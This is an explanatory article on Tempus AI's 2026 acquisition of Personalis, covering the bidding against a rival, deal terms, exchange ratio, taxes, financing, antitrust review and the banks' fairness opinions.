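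By the summer, there was little difference between an indicative value and an offer. Personalis's lawyers sent Tempus a draft merger agreement on June 28. Three days later, Morgan Stanley relayed a list of objections from Tempus and its lawyers and explained that Tempus could not send its own draft without permission.

Party A had no such restriction in early June, but it still made its first offer of 2026 by telephone and declined to put it in writing because Personalis had a duty to notify its partners.

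### From $9 to $15

Lefkofsky gave the first indication of price on April 23, when he told Hall that a premium of 35% to 40% might be possible. He didn't say which share price the premium would apply to. The directors took him to mean an offer of about $9.00 a share, which implies a starting price of around $6.50. But when they discussed it over dinner five days later, the shares had just closed at $5.50, and the same premium on that price would have meant an offer of only $7.43 to $7.70.

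Personalis replied that it wanted a price in the mid-teens, almost three times what its shares were trading for. It could ask for that much because it didn't need to sell. It had cash for about two more years, Medicare had agreed to cover two uses of its test, and the directors expected more coverage soon. They also thought the market was undervaluing the company.

When Tempus suggested about $11 a share on May 27, Personalis's shares were trading at about $9. By June 5, after news of two more Medicare decisions, they had risen to about $12, above Tempus's indication. On June 9, Personalis's board gave Tempus an exact figure for the first time, asking for at least $15.00 a share, all of it paid when the deal closed.

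Tempus tried to bridge the gap with a conditional payment. On June 18, Morgan Stanley described a package worth up to $13.75, of which $11.50 was certain. Shareholders would get the other $2.25 only if Personalis met a performance target still to be agreed, and not until at least a year after closing. The $11.50 was below the share price two weeks earlier.

Conditional payments had seemed more useful in April, when the board expected further Medicare decisions and could have tied a payment to them. By late May, Personalis had won those decisions and had no similar milestone coming up. Tempus also wanted Personalis to have at least $175 million in cash at closing. At the rate Personalis planned to spend, its cash would have fallen below that level by mid-November unless it raised more.

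The day before Tempus suggested $13.75 a share, Party A had returned with an offer of $1.5 billion for the whole company. Personalis's bankers calculated that this was about $12.82 a share. Hall suspected that Party A knew or had guessed that Personalis was talking to Tempus.

At five meetings between February and early June, the board had put off contacting other bidders, partly for fear of damaging its relationship with Tempus. With two companies now interested, the directors decided on June 19 to seek competing bids. Their bankers told Tempus and Party A that others were interested and invited Party B to bid. Each was to offer at least $15.00. Merck and another listed company, Party C, received formal notices and declined to bid.

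Competition between Tempus and Party A quickly raised the offers. On June 22, Morgan Stanley said that Tempus might be able to offer $15.00, described this as the most Tempus could pay, and asked for exclusive talks until the deal was signed. The same day, Party A's chief executive said that his company could match that price. The board refused to give Tempus exclusivity and told Party A that $15.00 was no longer enough. On June 30, Party A raised its offer to $16.23 in stock.

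### Tempus leaves and comes back

On July 2, the board asked the three companies for their best prices by July 10. The directors knew this might drive Tempus away, since it had already said $15.00 was its limit. Later that day, Morgan Stanley said Tempus could not go higher and was suspending the talks.

The rising share price, which had helped the board bargain with Tempus, led Party B to drop out on July 10. Personalis's shares closed at $14.07 that day, and Party B said it couldn't offer a meaningful premium over the market price.

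Party A said the same day that it expected to offer between $18.00 and $20.75, all in stock. Personalis had asked for a single number, but Party A wanted until July 15 to provide one. Party A's chief executive told Hall to expect the high end of the range.

The directors doubted that Party A would pay the top of its range. They thought its final offer might be near $18.00, a price they were unlikely to accept from Party A, or that Party A might only be trying to disrupt a sale to someone else. So they used its range to bring Tempus back. On July 11, their bankers told Morgan Stanley that Personalis was considering an indication of more than $20 a share, but would invite a proposal from Tempus at $17.50. Only the top of Party A's range was above $20.

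Two days later, Tempus offered $16.25 a share, which Morgan Stanley again described as the most Tempus could pay. Tempus had said twice that it couldn't exceed $15.00, but hearing about a higher bid led it to add $1.25. The increase was worth roughly $130 million to the other shareholders. In explaining their decision, the directors said their negotiations had produced five increases from Tempus, but the account of the talks includes only four.

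On July 15, six days after Party A gave its price range, its chief executive still couldn't name a price and said that Party A probably couldn't sign by July 20. Party A's board also wanted Personalis to obtain a waiver from Party C, which had rights under an existing contract if Personalis was acquired. Personalis's directors thought that seeking the waiver would delay a deal and that Party C might refuse.

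On July 16, the directors agreed to keep negotiating with Tempus at $16.25. Party A's chief executive called later that day to say his board wouldn't approve more than $17.00 and needed more time. By then, Personalis favored Tempus. Party A never put its final price in writing.

### Why $16.25 beat $17.00

The board compared the offers by what it called "risk-adjusted value," which depends on the price, how likely the deal is to close, and how long closing would take.

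The main risk with Party A was antitrust review. US regulators can sue to stop a merger they think would harm competition, and their review can take many months. Hall had told Party A in April that the two companies competed and should expect a long review. Party A's chief executive said in June that he didn't see this as a significant obstacle. Tempus also sold an MRD test of its own, but the Personalis board expected approval to be much quicker and more certain with Tempus as the buyer.

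A blocked merger could have left Personalis worse off than no merger. The company would have spent a year or more under limits on how it ran its business, while losing money and perhaps employees. It might also have lost Tempus, which would have had good reason to find another test to sell once a rival had agreed to buy Personalis.

The board therefore wanted Party A to promise to sell parts of its business or fight in court if regulators objected. It also wanted Party A to finance Personalis while the deal awaited approval and to pay a fee if regulators stopped it. Party A proposed a fee of $200 million, according to Tempus's registration statement. That was about $1.71 a share and would have covered about two years of Personalis's planned spending, but the directors still considered Party A's commitments too weak.

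Such a comparison can be made with a simple formula, where p is the chance that the deal closes, t is the number of years until the result is known, and r is the yearly return shareholders could earn elsewhere. The fallback is what a share would be worth if the deal failed.

Value today = [p × price + (1 − p) × fallback] ÷ (1 + r)^t

The assumptions in this example are illustrative and are not the board's. Suppose Tempus has a 95% chance of closing and needs six months, while Party A has a 65% chance and needs 18 months. If the deal fails, Personalis's shares are worth $10 each, plus $1.71 a share from Party A's fee if Party A was the buyer. Shareholders could earn 10% a year elsewhere.

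| Buyer | Price | Chance of closing | Time | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempus | $16.25 | 95% | 6 months | $15.20 |
| Tempus | $17.50 | 95% | 6 months | $16.33 |
| Party A | $17.00 | 65% | 18 months | $13.13 |
| Party A | $20.75 | 65% | 18 months | $15.24 |

The example is consistent with what Personalis's bankers told the board on July 10, that $17.50 from Tempus would probably be worth more than $20.75 from Party A. But this depends heavily on the guess about regulators. If Party A's chance of closing were above about 79%, its $20.75 offer would have been better.

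The final choice was much easier, because the board didn't have to be very pessimistic about regulators to prefer Tempus. Party A's $17.00 was less than 5% above Tempus's $16.25, and at a 10% annual return, six months of extra waiting would cancel the difference. In the example, even if Party A were certain to close, its $17.00 would be worth only $14.74 today because of the longer wait.

It is harder to say what Party A would have paid if Personalis had invited it in earlier. Tempus had been studying Personalis's confidential information since February, while Party A and Party B had only from about the start of July to prepare their best offers by July 10. The directors had reason to hurry because a leak could have moved the share prices on which the offers depended. Party A had also been pursuing Personalis since 2024 and still couldn't settle on a price when it was given extra days. Even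 so, the board gave Tempus an advantage by waiting until June to open the contest and then seeking to sign in July.

### Rumors before the announcement

News of the talks began to spread in the final week. By July 16, financial reporters had contacted both of Personalis's banks about rumors of a sale, and several websites published stories later that day. *Paukenschlag* (2026), a German article for investors, mentions a media report that several buyers were interested. According to Osborne, the rumors were that Merck and other companies with stakes in Personalis might take it over. This was partly right, since Tempus had a stake, but Merck had told Personalis in June that it wasn't interested.

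Personalis's shares had jumped before any of those stories appeared. Lincoln reported that they were up 13.1% on July 13, the day Tempus raised its price to $16.25. At about $15.91, they were only about 34 cents below that price, which Tempus had not yet made public. They fell to $14.68 by July 16, then rose to about $15.39 the next day, after the stories came out.

Personalis's bankers told the board on July 16 that takeover speculation had already inflated the share price. The directors nevertheless used that day's close of $14.68 as the "unaffected" price and calculated that Tempus's offer carried a premium of about 11%. If the bankers were right, using that price understated the premium.

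### One formal offer

On Saturday, July 18, the board decided to let Tempus make a proposal. Tempus had been discussing a deal in which Personalis's shareholders could choose to take up to 25% of the price in cash, but it then asked to decide the split itself, with up to 50% in cash and the rest in Tempus shares. The directors accepted this on Sunday morning, partly because the deal was likely to close quickly and partly because the number of Tempus shares would generally adjust to keep the value at $16.25.

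Personalis's lawyers then lifted the standstill until 10 p.m. on Sunday, July 21. Tempus sent its first formal offer that day, about eight months after Lefkofsky first raised the idea of a deal. The board unanimously approved the merger the same day. The companies finished the contract overnight and announced the deal before the stock market opened on Monday.

A month later, some investors thought Personalis had sold too soon. Merck and Moderna had announced good results for a personalized cancer therapy that uses Personalis's tumor sequencing, and Personalis's shares rose 22% in two days as investors bet on a renegotiation. But according to Semafor's *Tempus AI’s biotech deal attracts investor attention* (2026), people following the deal saw little that Personalis or Merck could do to change the terms.

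## What did shareholders receive, and how was the deal completed?

On December 1, 2026, Personalis's shareholders received $16.25 per share in cash for about 39% of their shares and 0.2445 Tempus shares for each of the rest. The July merger agreement had set the price, but not how much of it Tempus would pay in cash or how many Tempus shares would make up the remainder. For part of the summer, Tempus's share price was low enough to put the deal at risk.

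### One price, three totals

Published sources give three totals for the deal, which was priced at $16.25 a share. Cooley's *Personalis to be Acquired by Tempus AI for $1.9 Billion* (2026) gives $1.9 billion. Tempus AI's investor presentation, *Acquisition of Personalis, Inc* (2026), gives $1.7 billion, or $1.5 billion without the stake Tempus already held. Tempus's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), gives only the $1.5 billion figure.

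All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The $1.9 billion is the equity value, the price of all Personalis's shares. According to secwatch.observer, 108,387,392 shares were outstanding on October 15, worth $1.76 billion at $16.25 each. The rest of the $1.9 billion is presumably for shares that employees and directors could receive through options and stock awards.

The $1.7 billion is the enterprise value, which subtracts Personalis's cash because the buyer gets that cash with the company. Subtracting Tempus's own shares as well gives $1.5 billion.

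| Step | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Shares outstanding, at $16.25 each | $1.76 billion |
| Plus options and stock awards | $0.14 billion |
| **Equity value** | **$1.9 billion** |
| Minus Personalis's cash and investments (June 2026) | $0.21 billion |
| **Enterprise value** | **$1.7 billion** |
| Minus the shares Tempus already owned | $0.21 billion |
| **Enterprise value without Tempus's stake** | **$1.5 billion** |

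The $1.5 billion is a fair measure of what the purchase cost Tempus, but the sellers received more because Tempus had to pay for their shares in full, including the part of the price that reflected Personalis's cash. At the October share count, the shares Tempus didn't already own cost it about $1.55 billion, excluding options and stock awards.

### How many Tempus shares for one Personalis share?

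In some mergers, the buyer promises a fixed number of its own shares, so the value of the payment moves with the buyer's share price until closing. Tempus and Personalis instead fixed the value and let the number of shares change, within a limit. The exchange ratio is the number of Tempus shares given for each Personalis share:

Exchange ratio = $16.25 ÷ Tempus's average share price, but never more than 0.3356

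The average, weighted by trading volume, covered the 15 consecutive trading days ending on the second trading day before closing. For a closing on December 1, those days ran from November 6 to November 27. The limit took effect at an average of $48.42, because $16.25 divided by $48.42 is 0.3356. If the average was below $46, Personalis could cancel the merger.

The table shows what one Personalis share would bring at different prices if Tempus paid entirely in stock.

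| Tempus's average price | Exchange ratio | Value per Personalis share | Who bears the risk of a lower Tempus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40.00 | 0.3356 | $13.42 | Personalis's shareholders, unless Personalis cancels |
| $47.00 | 0.3356 | $15.77 | Personalis's shareholders |
| $48.42 | 0.3356 | $16.25 | Personalis's shareholders, from this price down |
| $80.00 | 0.2031 | $16.25 | Tempus's existing shareholders |

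As long as Tempus's average share price stayed above $48.42, its existing shareholders carried the risk of a fall in the price. If the average had dropped from $80 to $50, Personalis's shareholders would still have received stock worth $16.25 for each of their shares, but Tempus would have had to issue 60% more stock. Tempus's existing shareholders also kept the benefit of any rise, since Tempus would then issue fewer shares.

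Between $46 and $48.42, Personalis's shareholders bore the loss, though it was small. At $46, they would have received $15.44 per share, 81 cents less than the agreed price.

If Tempus's stock fell below $46, nothing limited Personalis shareholders' losses unless Personalis used its right to cancel the deal. At $40, the board would have had to choose between accepting $13.42 a share and staying independent. In July, it had treated $14.68 as Personalis's share price before the offer, so accepting would have meant selling at a discount. Refusing would also have been risky, because Personalis's shares would probably have fallen once the merger was off.

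The board would also have had little time to decide, because it could cancel only after the companies had calculated the final ratio and no later than 8 a.m. New York time on the day of closing.

This was a real possibility for a while. According to Tempus AI's registration statement, Tempus's shares closed below $46 several times between the July announcement and the end of August. Those dips didn't matter by themselves, because only the average price just before the merger closed counted. But if the merger had been ready to close during a long enough slump, Personalis's shareholders would have received less than $15.44 for each share paid in stock, or the deal might have collapsed.

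By November, Tempus's shares had recovered. The final exchange ratio of 0.2445 implies an average Tempus share price of about $66.46, 44% above the level at which Personalis could have cancelled the deal. Personalis shareholders therefore received the full $16.25 per share, but no more. Because of the recovery, Tempus issued 27% fewer shares for each Personalis share than it would have at $48.42.

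Under the agreement, if someone had bought Tempus before the merger closed, the companies would have used the price offered for each Tempus share instead of the 15-day average. Without this rule, a high offer for Tempus shortly before closing could have given Personalis's shareholders a windfall, because the average would still have included lower prices from before the offer.

### Tempus's choice of cash or stock

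Tempus could pay cash for up to half of the Personalis shares, at $16.25 each, and had until a few days before closing to decide. Individual shareholders couldn't choose all cash or all stock, because Tempus had to apply the same split to everyone.

Tempus's choice between cash and stock made little difference to the value shareholders received as long as its average share price was above $48.42. Below that price, shareholders were better off with cash. At an average of $40, for example, a payment that was half cash would have been worth $14.84 a share, compared with $13.42 for one entirely in stock. Tempus therefore had an incentive to pay in stock below $48.42, since that would have been cheaper, at least at market prices.

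Tempus chose to pay cash for 36,923,077 shares, according to secwatch.observer. At $16.25 a share, that comes within about a dollar of $600 million, so Tempus evidently picked a round sum and calculated the number of shares from it. It could have paid cash for half of the shares it didn't own, which would have taken about $777 million.

Tempus's choice between cash and stock depended on where it expected its own share price to go. The $600 million in cash replaced about 9 million new Tempus shares. If Tempus's shares later rise to $100, those 9 million would be worth about $900 million, and paying cash will have saved its existing shareholders $300 million before interest. If the shares fall to $40, the 9 million would be worth $361 million, and Tempus would have done better to issue them.

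Tempus paid for the remaining shares with its own Class A stock, worth about $900 million according to secwatch.observer. If Tempus still owned the 12.7 million Personalis shares it had bought by August 2024, other shareholders held about 95.7 million, based on the October share count. Tempus paid cash for 36.9 million of these and exchanged stock for the other 58.7 million. At 0.2445 Tempus shares for each Personalis share, it issued about 14.4 million new shares, worth about $955 million at the average price. It also issued shares for some of the options and stock awards.

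If Tempus had paid entirely in stock at the maximum ratio, it would have issued about 32 million shares, more than twice as many.

### What a holder of 1,000 shares received

The table applies the final terms to a holding of 1,000 Personalis shares. It uses the October share count, so the actual split may have differed slightly.

| Personalis shares | What the holder received | Value |
|---|---|---|
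| About 386 | Cash | $6,272 |
| About 614 | 150 Tempus shares | $9,969 |
| – | Cash for the remaining fraction of a Tempus share | $9 |
| **1,000** | | **$16,250** |

The 150 Tempus shares were worth $9,969 only at the average price of $66.46. If Tempus was trading at $60 when the holder received the shares, the whole payment was worth about $15,280, and at $72 about $17,080. The agreement protected the sellers from most changes in Tempus's price between July and November, but not from changes after the 15 days ended.

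If Merck kept all the Personalis shares it bought for $50 million in December 2024, it received about $88 million in cash and 2.1 million Tempus shares on the same terms.

Personalis had no controlling shareholder, but Lefkofsky controls Tempus, so Personalis shareholders also ended up with less voting power. Each Class A share carries one vote, while Lefkofsky owns all the Class B shares, which carry 30 votes each. Former Personalis shareholders who disagree with how he runs the combined company can sell their shares, but they have little chance of outvoting him.

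### Options and stock awards

Personalis had paid its employees partly in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which turn into shares if the employee stays long enough. The deal treated options differently depending on whether their holders had already earned the right to use them.

Suppose an employee had options to buy 1,000 Personalis shares at $6 each. At the merger price, the options were worth $10.25 each, or $10,250 in total. If the employee had already earned them, Tempus cancelled them and gave the employee about 154 Tempus shares of the same total value.

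If the employee hadn't yet earned the options, they became options to buy about 244 Tempus shares at roughly $24.54 each. Their value was the same, but the employee still had to stay for the rest of the original vesting period to receive it. Restricted stock units held by employees became Tempus units in the same way. Options to buy Personalis shares at more than $16.25 were worth nothing at the merger price, and Tempus cancelled them without payment.

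Converting unearned awards helped Tempus keep the people who know how to run the test. If Tempus had paid out the awards at closing, employees could have taken the money and left.

### Taxes on the payment

Tempus and Personalis designed the merger to count as a "reorganization" under US tax law. This let shareholders put off paying tax on the part of their gain they received as stock. To protect that tax treatment, the agreement required Tempus stock to make up at least 40% of the total value paid. If the stock fell short of 40%, Tempus would have had to reduce the cash. In the end, stock made up about 61%.

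Under these rules, US shareholders generally owe tax on their gain or on the cash they received, whichever is smaller. They can't deduct a loss until they sell the Tempus shares. For someone with 1,000 shares, the result depends on what they paid for them.

| Original price per share | Gain or loss on 1,000 shares | Gain taxed now |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $11,250 gain | $6,272 |
| $14 | $2,250 gain | $2,250 |
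| $20 | $3,750 loss | None |

The shareholder who paid $5 can put off tax on almost $5,000 of gain until they sell the Tempus shares. The one who paid $14 gets no delay, because the cash was larger than the whole gain. (The table ignores the few dollars paid for the fraction of a share, which has its own tax treatment.)

Because Tempus paid partly in cash, many shareholders who had made a profit owed more tax immediately, even though the cash didn't change the total price. If Tempus had paid only in stock, these shareholders would generally have owed nothing until they sold the stock.

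### Borrowing $500 million

Tempus borrowed most of the cash. On November 25, it signed a credit agreement with lenders led by Ares Capital, a US firm that lends to companies, and it drew $500 million on November 30, the day before closing. It borrowed $385 million of this in term loans, which a borrower takes out once and repays by a set date. The other $115 million came from a revolving credit line, which Tempus can repay and draw on again. The remaining $100 million of the cash presumably came from Tempus's own funds.

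The term loans are senior and secured, so if Tempus can't repay them, the lenders have a claim on its assets ahead of most other creditors. Such loans usually carry a much higher interest rate than Tempus's existing $750 million of convertible notes, which pay only 0.75% a year. Investors accepted that low rate because they can exchange the notes for Tempus shares and profit if the shares rise far enough. The new loans leave any such gain with Tempus's shareholders but cost more cash each year.

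At a hypothetical rate of 9%, the $500 million in loans would cost Tempus $45 million a year in interest, a heavy burden for a company that expected adjusted EBITDA of about $65 million in 2026. Interest doesn't reduce adjusted EBITDA, but it reduces free cash flow, so the loans make it harder for Lefkofsky to keep his promise that both would improve in 2027.

Tempus already had about $1.4 billion of long-term debt at the end of June, according to its registration statement. If it didn't use the new money to repay any of that, its debt rose to about $1.9 billion. Tempus also warned in the statement that completing the merger might breach the terms of its existing debt. It would then need its lenders' permission or new loans.

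Personalis shareholders didn't face the risk, common in deals that depend on loans, that lenders would back out and leave the buyer unable to pay. Tempus had said it would choose to pay cash only if it had the money, and it could have paid entirely in stock if no one had been willing to lend.

### What if a better offer had come?

After July 20, Personalis could no longer seek other buyers, but it could respond to unsolicited offers. For example, it could have responded if Party A, the rival bidder, had returned in September with a written offer of $20 a share.

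Personalis's board could have shared information and negotiated with Party A if it decided that the offer was better than Tempus's or could lead to a better one. It would then have had to give Tempus five business days to propose new terms. If Tempus's response was still worse, the board could have advised shareholders to reject the merger with Tempus.

The board couldn't, however, have cancelled the agreement with Tempus to accept Party A's offer. Unless Tempus chose to end the agreement, Personalis still had to put the merger to a vote, even if its own directors were against it. Lawyers call this a "force-the-vote" provision. It would have been a serious obstacle for Party A, which would have had to wait for a shareholder meeting while Tempus and Merck, with about a quarter of the votes between them, had promised to support the merger. (Merck's promise had some limits.)

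Personalis might also have owed Tempus a $76.8 million termination fee. Tempus could have ended the agreement and collected the fee as soon as the board turned against the merger. Personalis would also have owed the fee if shareholders had voted the merger down after Party A's offer became public and the company had then signed another deal within 12 months and later completed it.

The fee was about 4% of Personalis's equity value, or 71 cents per outstanding share. A rival buyer would in effect have paid it, because it would have owned Personalis after closing. A rival willing to spend $17.00 a share, the most Party A's board would approve in July, could therefore have offered shareholders only about $16.29, or 4 cents more than Tempus. The fee alone wouldn't have stopped a rival willing to spend $20 a share, and the forced vote would have been the larger problem.

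Tempus also agreed to pay a $76.8 million fee, but under much narrower conditions. It would have owed the fee only if antitrust law blocked the merger or delayed it past the final deadline, and only if this was mainly because Tempus had broken its promise to seek approval. If regulators had stopped the merger despite Tempus's best efforts, Personalis would have received no fee. This was much weaker protection against a regulatory block than Party A had proposed, which was a $200 million fee if regulators blocked its purchase.

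The board could accept that because it expected regulators to approve a sale to Tempus quickly. Still, the agreement didn't let either company end the deal over a delay until April 20, 2027. If antitrust approval was the only thing missing, that date could move to October 2027 and then to April 2028, 21 months after signing. Until closing, Personalis had to run its business within limits set by the agreement.

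### The antitrust reviews

US law requires companies to report large mergers to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait, normally for 30 days, before completing them. If the regulators still have serious concerns, they can demand many more documents through a "second request", which often adds months.

Tempus made its filing on July 31. The 30th day was a Sunday, so the waiting period would have ended on Monday, August 31. According to its registration statement, dated August 31, Tempus planned to withdraw the filing that day and expected to resubmit it on September 2. Companies often do this to give regulators another 30 days to finish, in the hope of avoiding a second request. The plan suggests that the regulators still had questions.

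The merger raised an obvious question about competition, because Tempus already owned an MRD test and was buying another. But Tempus's salespeople were already selling both tests, and the merger left Personalis's largest competitors in place.

If Tempus refiled on September 2, the second waiting period ran until October 2. The merger couldn't legally close until the waiting period ended, so regulators must have let it expire or ended it early by December 1. They probably didn't make a second request, because answering one and waiting for a decision usually takes longer than the three months between the new filing and the closing.

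In the United Kingdom, where Personalis has a subsidiary, companies don't have to report a merger in advance, but the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate one on its own initiative. Personalis sent the authority a voluntary briefing paper on August 3 to find out whether it would investigate. Ten days later, the authority replied that it had no further questions "at this stage", which left it free to investigate later. If it had done so before the deal closed, the companies would have needed its approval.

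### Closing the deal

The companies had told investors in July to expect the deal to close in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest. Besides antitrust clearance, they needed the US Securities and Exchange Commission to declare the registration statement effective and Nasdaq to approve the new Tempus shares for trading. Personalis could refuse to close unless its lawyers gave an opinion that the merger qualified for the planned tax treatment.

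Tempus's shareholders didn't vote on the merger. Personalis's shareholders approved it on November 30. The registration statement had warned them that they might have to vote without knowing the exchange ratio, but the meeting was so close to closing that the 15-day period had already ended. Personalis reported the ratio of 0.2445 the same day, though shareholders who had sent in their votes weeks earlier knew only the formula.

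The merger closed the next day, a little over four months after the companies signed the agreement. It involved two companies that Tempus had set up for the purpose in July. First, Aviary Development merged into Personalis, which made Personalis a subsidiary of Tempus. Personalis then merged into Toucan Development, which was to be renamed Personalis, LLC. The second step was for tax reasons and did not affect what shareholders received.

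## Was the price fair?

Personalis's shareholders probably received a fair price, though the premium over the market price was small. Two investment banks told Personalis's board that $16.25 a share was fair to its shareholders, and a third told Tempus's board that it was fair to Tempus. But the banks' assumptions differed so much that replacing one bank's with another's could double or halve the estimated value of Personalis.

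### Compared with which share price?

A buyer of a listed company normally pays more than the market price, and investors call the difference the premium. In the July announcement, Personalis gave premiums of 6% over the last closing price and 28% over a 30-day average price from before the takeover reports. Other comparison prices give very different premiums. Most of the prices in this table come from Tempus's registration statement.

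| Starting point | Personalis share price | Premium at $16.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest close in the year to July 15, 2026 | $4.41 | 268% |
| April 28 | $5.50 | 195% |
| May 27 | about $9 | about 80% |
| 30-day average, June 3 to July 16 | $12.72 | 28% |
| July 15 close | $15.79 | 3% |
| July 16, just before the first takeover report | $14.68 | 11% |
| July 17, last close before the announcement | $15.39 | 6% |

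The April price is too low for a fair comparison, because Medicare had not yet announced coverage for two of the test's four uses. That news would have raised the share price without a takeover. The mid-July prices are probably too high, since traders seem to have been betting on a sale. *Tempus AI will AKTIONÄR-Tipp schlucken* (2026), a German article for investors, put the shares' rise since late May at 70% in its headline.

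A better starting point may be early June, after the Medicare news but before most of the bidding. Personalis's shares were then trading at about $12, which makes the premium about 35%. The 28% figure is close to that because its 30-day period began on June 3.

The premium looks low beside those in other diagnostics deals. Centerview, one of Personalis's two banks, considered premiums of 10% to 55% reasonable and applied them to the $14.68 price, which gave $16.15 to $22.75 a share. Tempus's bank, Morgan Stanley, applied premiums of 5% to 51% to the July 15 close of $15.79. A 5% premium would have brought the price to $16.58 a share, more than Tempus paid. Both banks treated these comparisons as background and did not base their opinions on them.

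On the other hand, $16.25 was higher than any closing price in the year to July 15. It was also 25% above the $13 median of analysts' price targets, which ranged from $10 to $18.

### What Personalis's managers expected

Personalis loses money, so its value depends almost entirely on its future results. Personalis's managers forecast its results as an independent company through 2039, and the board told its banks to rely on those figures. Tempus's managers made their own, much more cautious forecast of Personalis as a Tempus subsidiary.

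The table shows both forecasts in millions of dollars. Free cash flow here is the cash left after operating costs, taxes and investment, before any payments to lenders.

| Year | Revenue, Personalis's forecast | Free cash flow, Personalis's forecast | Revenue, Tempus's forecast | Free cash flow, Tempus's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 90 | –125 | 79 | –112 |
| 2028 | 272 | –66 | 172 | –110 |
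| 2030 | 758 | 6 | 333 | –56 |
| 2032 | 1,575 | 216 | 623 | –34 |
| 2035 | 2,539 | 477 | 1,484 | 128 |
| 2039 | 3,467 | 708 | 3,539 | 653 |

Personalis's managers expected revenue to grow by an average of about 32% a year for 13 years. By 2039, the company would take in about 17% of the $20 billion that it and Tempus had estimated for the MRD market. Gross margin would rise from less than 20% of revenue to about 70%. The forecast depended on how many tests doctors would order, how many uses insurers would pay for, and how much sequencing drug companies would need for personalized cancer therapies. It also assumed that Personalis could keep raising money by selling new shares and use $519 million of past losses to reduce its taxes.

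Tempus had seen Personalis's revenue forecast through 2030 and cut the 2030 figure by more than half. Tempus sold most of the tests, so it was well placed to judge how quickly orders would grow. Its managers also wanted their board to approve the purchase, which gave them a reason to be optimistic and makes their caution more credible. They expected revenue to catch up eventually, and their forecast for 2039 was slightly higher than that of Personalis's managers.

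### What the banks concluded

A fairness opinion is an investment bank's letter saying whether a price is fair from a financial point of view. It does not say that the price is the best available or that selling is a good idea. Centerview and TD Cowen wrote opinions for Personalis's board, and Morgan Stanley wrote one for Tempus's board.

All three banks used the same three methods. They looked at what investors were paying for similar listed companies, relative to revenue, and at what buyers had paid in earlier deals. They also used discounted cash flow analysis, which adds up the cash a company is expected to produce, after reducing each amount to account for the wait and the risk.

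| | Centerview | TD Cowen | Morgan Stanley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Personalis | Personalis | Tempus |
| Value per share, similar companies | $8.95–$14.15 | $6.17–$16.66 | $6.80–$16.80 |
| Value per share, earlier deals | $7.75–$16.05 | $5.66–$14.41 | $5.15–$17.85 |
| Value per share, discounted cash flow | $11.05–$16.75 | $10.56–$12.65 | $17.00–$28.55 |
| Discount rate | 16.5%–19% | 19%–21% | 11.8%–13.8% |
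| Yearly growth after the forecast ends | 5%–7% | 3%–5% | 3.5%–4.5% |
| Total fee | $29.4 million | about $15 million | $15 million |
| Part due only if the deal closed | $28.4 million | about $14 million | $12 million |

(TD Cowen used two measures of revenue for each of the first two methods, and the table combines them.)

The $16.25 price was near or above the top of every range that Personalis's banks calculated, so by their estimates Personalis did well. Tempus may also have got a bargain, because the price was below the entire cash flow range calculated by its own bank, Morgan Stanley.

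The banks earned most of their fees only if the deal closed. Such fees are common, but they give a bank little reason to call a price unfair at the last moment. Morgan Stanley had also earned $25 million to $45 million from Tempus in the previous two years, and TD Cowen had earned less than $5 million, partly for helping to sell Tempus's shares to the public. Centerview had earned nothing from either company in that period. The banks relied on the managers' forecasts without checking them independently.

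TD Cowen's cash flow valuation of Personalis fell during the talks, from $11.19–$15.05 a share in February to $10.87–$13.13 in June and $10.56–$12.65 in July. Over the same months, Medicare coverage widened and Personalis's share price almost doubled. TD Cowen attributed the changes in its valuation to new market data, different discount rates and updated forecasts. The $16.25 offer was above even the February range, which weakens any suspicion that the bank lowered its valuation to make the offer look better.

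### How the discount rate changes the value

The discount rate is the yearly return investors would want for taking the risk. A future payment is worth less today if the rate is higher or the wait is longer. Suppose Personalis will produce $100 in 13 years. At 12.8%, the middle of Morgan Stanley's range, that money is worth about $21 today. It is worth about $12 at 17.75%, the middle of Centerview's range, and $9 at 20%, the middle of TD Cowen's. The choice of rate matters a great deal for Personalis because nearly all its expected profit was many years away.

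The next table applies the three rates to both forecasts. It assumes cash flow grows 4% a year after the forecast ends, adds Personalis's $211 million of cash, and divides the total by 117 million shares. It leaves out the tax savings from past losses and the effect of selling new shares, so the results differ somewhat from the banks'.

| Discount rate | Value per share, Personalis's forecast | Value per share, Tempus's forecast |
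|---|---|---|
| 12.8% (Morgan Stanley) | about $25 | about $20 |
| 17.75% (Centerview) | about $12 | about $8 |
| 20% (TD Cowen) | about $10 | about $5 |

The choice of rate matters more than the choice of forecast. If Centerview had used Morgan Stanley's rate on the forecast it was given, $16.25 would have looked far too low. If Morgan Stanley had used Centerview's rate on Tempus's forecast, Tempus would seem to have paid about twice what Personalis was worth.

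Centerview and Morgan Stanley both described their discount rates as estimates of Personalis's cost of capital, the return its investors required. It is hard to see why two such estimates, made in the same week, should differ by about five percentage points. One argument for using different rates is that the forecasts differed. Personalis's forecast was very ambitious, and a high discount rate is one way to allow for the chance that it wouldn't come true. Tempus's forecast was already cautious, so it needed less of an adjustment.

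Centerview's assumption about later growth favored Personalis. Its upper figure, 7% a year forever, is faster than the US economy has grown in recent decades, even including inflation. If growth were 4% instead, Personalis's forecast would justify a price of $16.25 at a discount rate of just under 16%. That is a reasonable return to require from a company that was losing more than $100 million a year and hoped to increase its revenue almost fortyfold.

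### Price compared with sales

Investors often value unprofitable companies by dividing the price by revenue. Personalis's enterprise value of about $1.7 billion, including Tempus's existing stake, was about 19 times the revenue the company expected in 2026 and about 15 times the $112 million it expected in the 12 months after June.

Centerview compared the second figure with five earlier deals.

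| Announced | Buyer | Company bought | Enterprise value ÷ next 12 months' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Roche | Foundation Medicine | 19.7 |
| July 2019 | Exact Sciences | Genomic Health | 5.5 |
| March 2021 | Roche | GenMark Diagnostics | 9.7 |
| December 2021 | Quidel | Ortho Clinical Diagnostics | 3.8 |
| November 2025 | Abbott | Exact Sciences | 6.3 |
| July 2026 | Tempus | Personalis | about 15 |

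Only Roche paid more relative to sales than Tempus did, when it bought Foundation Medicine. The most recent of the five deals is Abbott's purchase of Exact Sciences, which also makes an MRD test. At Abbott's multiple of 6.3 times sales, a Personalis share would have been worth only about $8.

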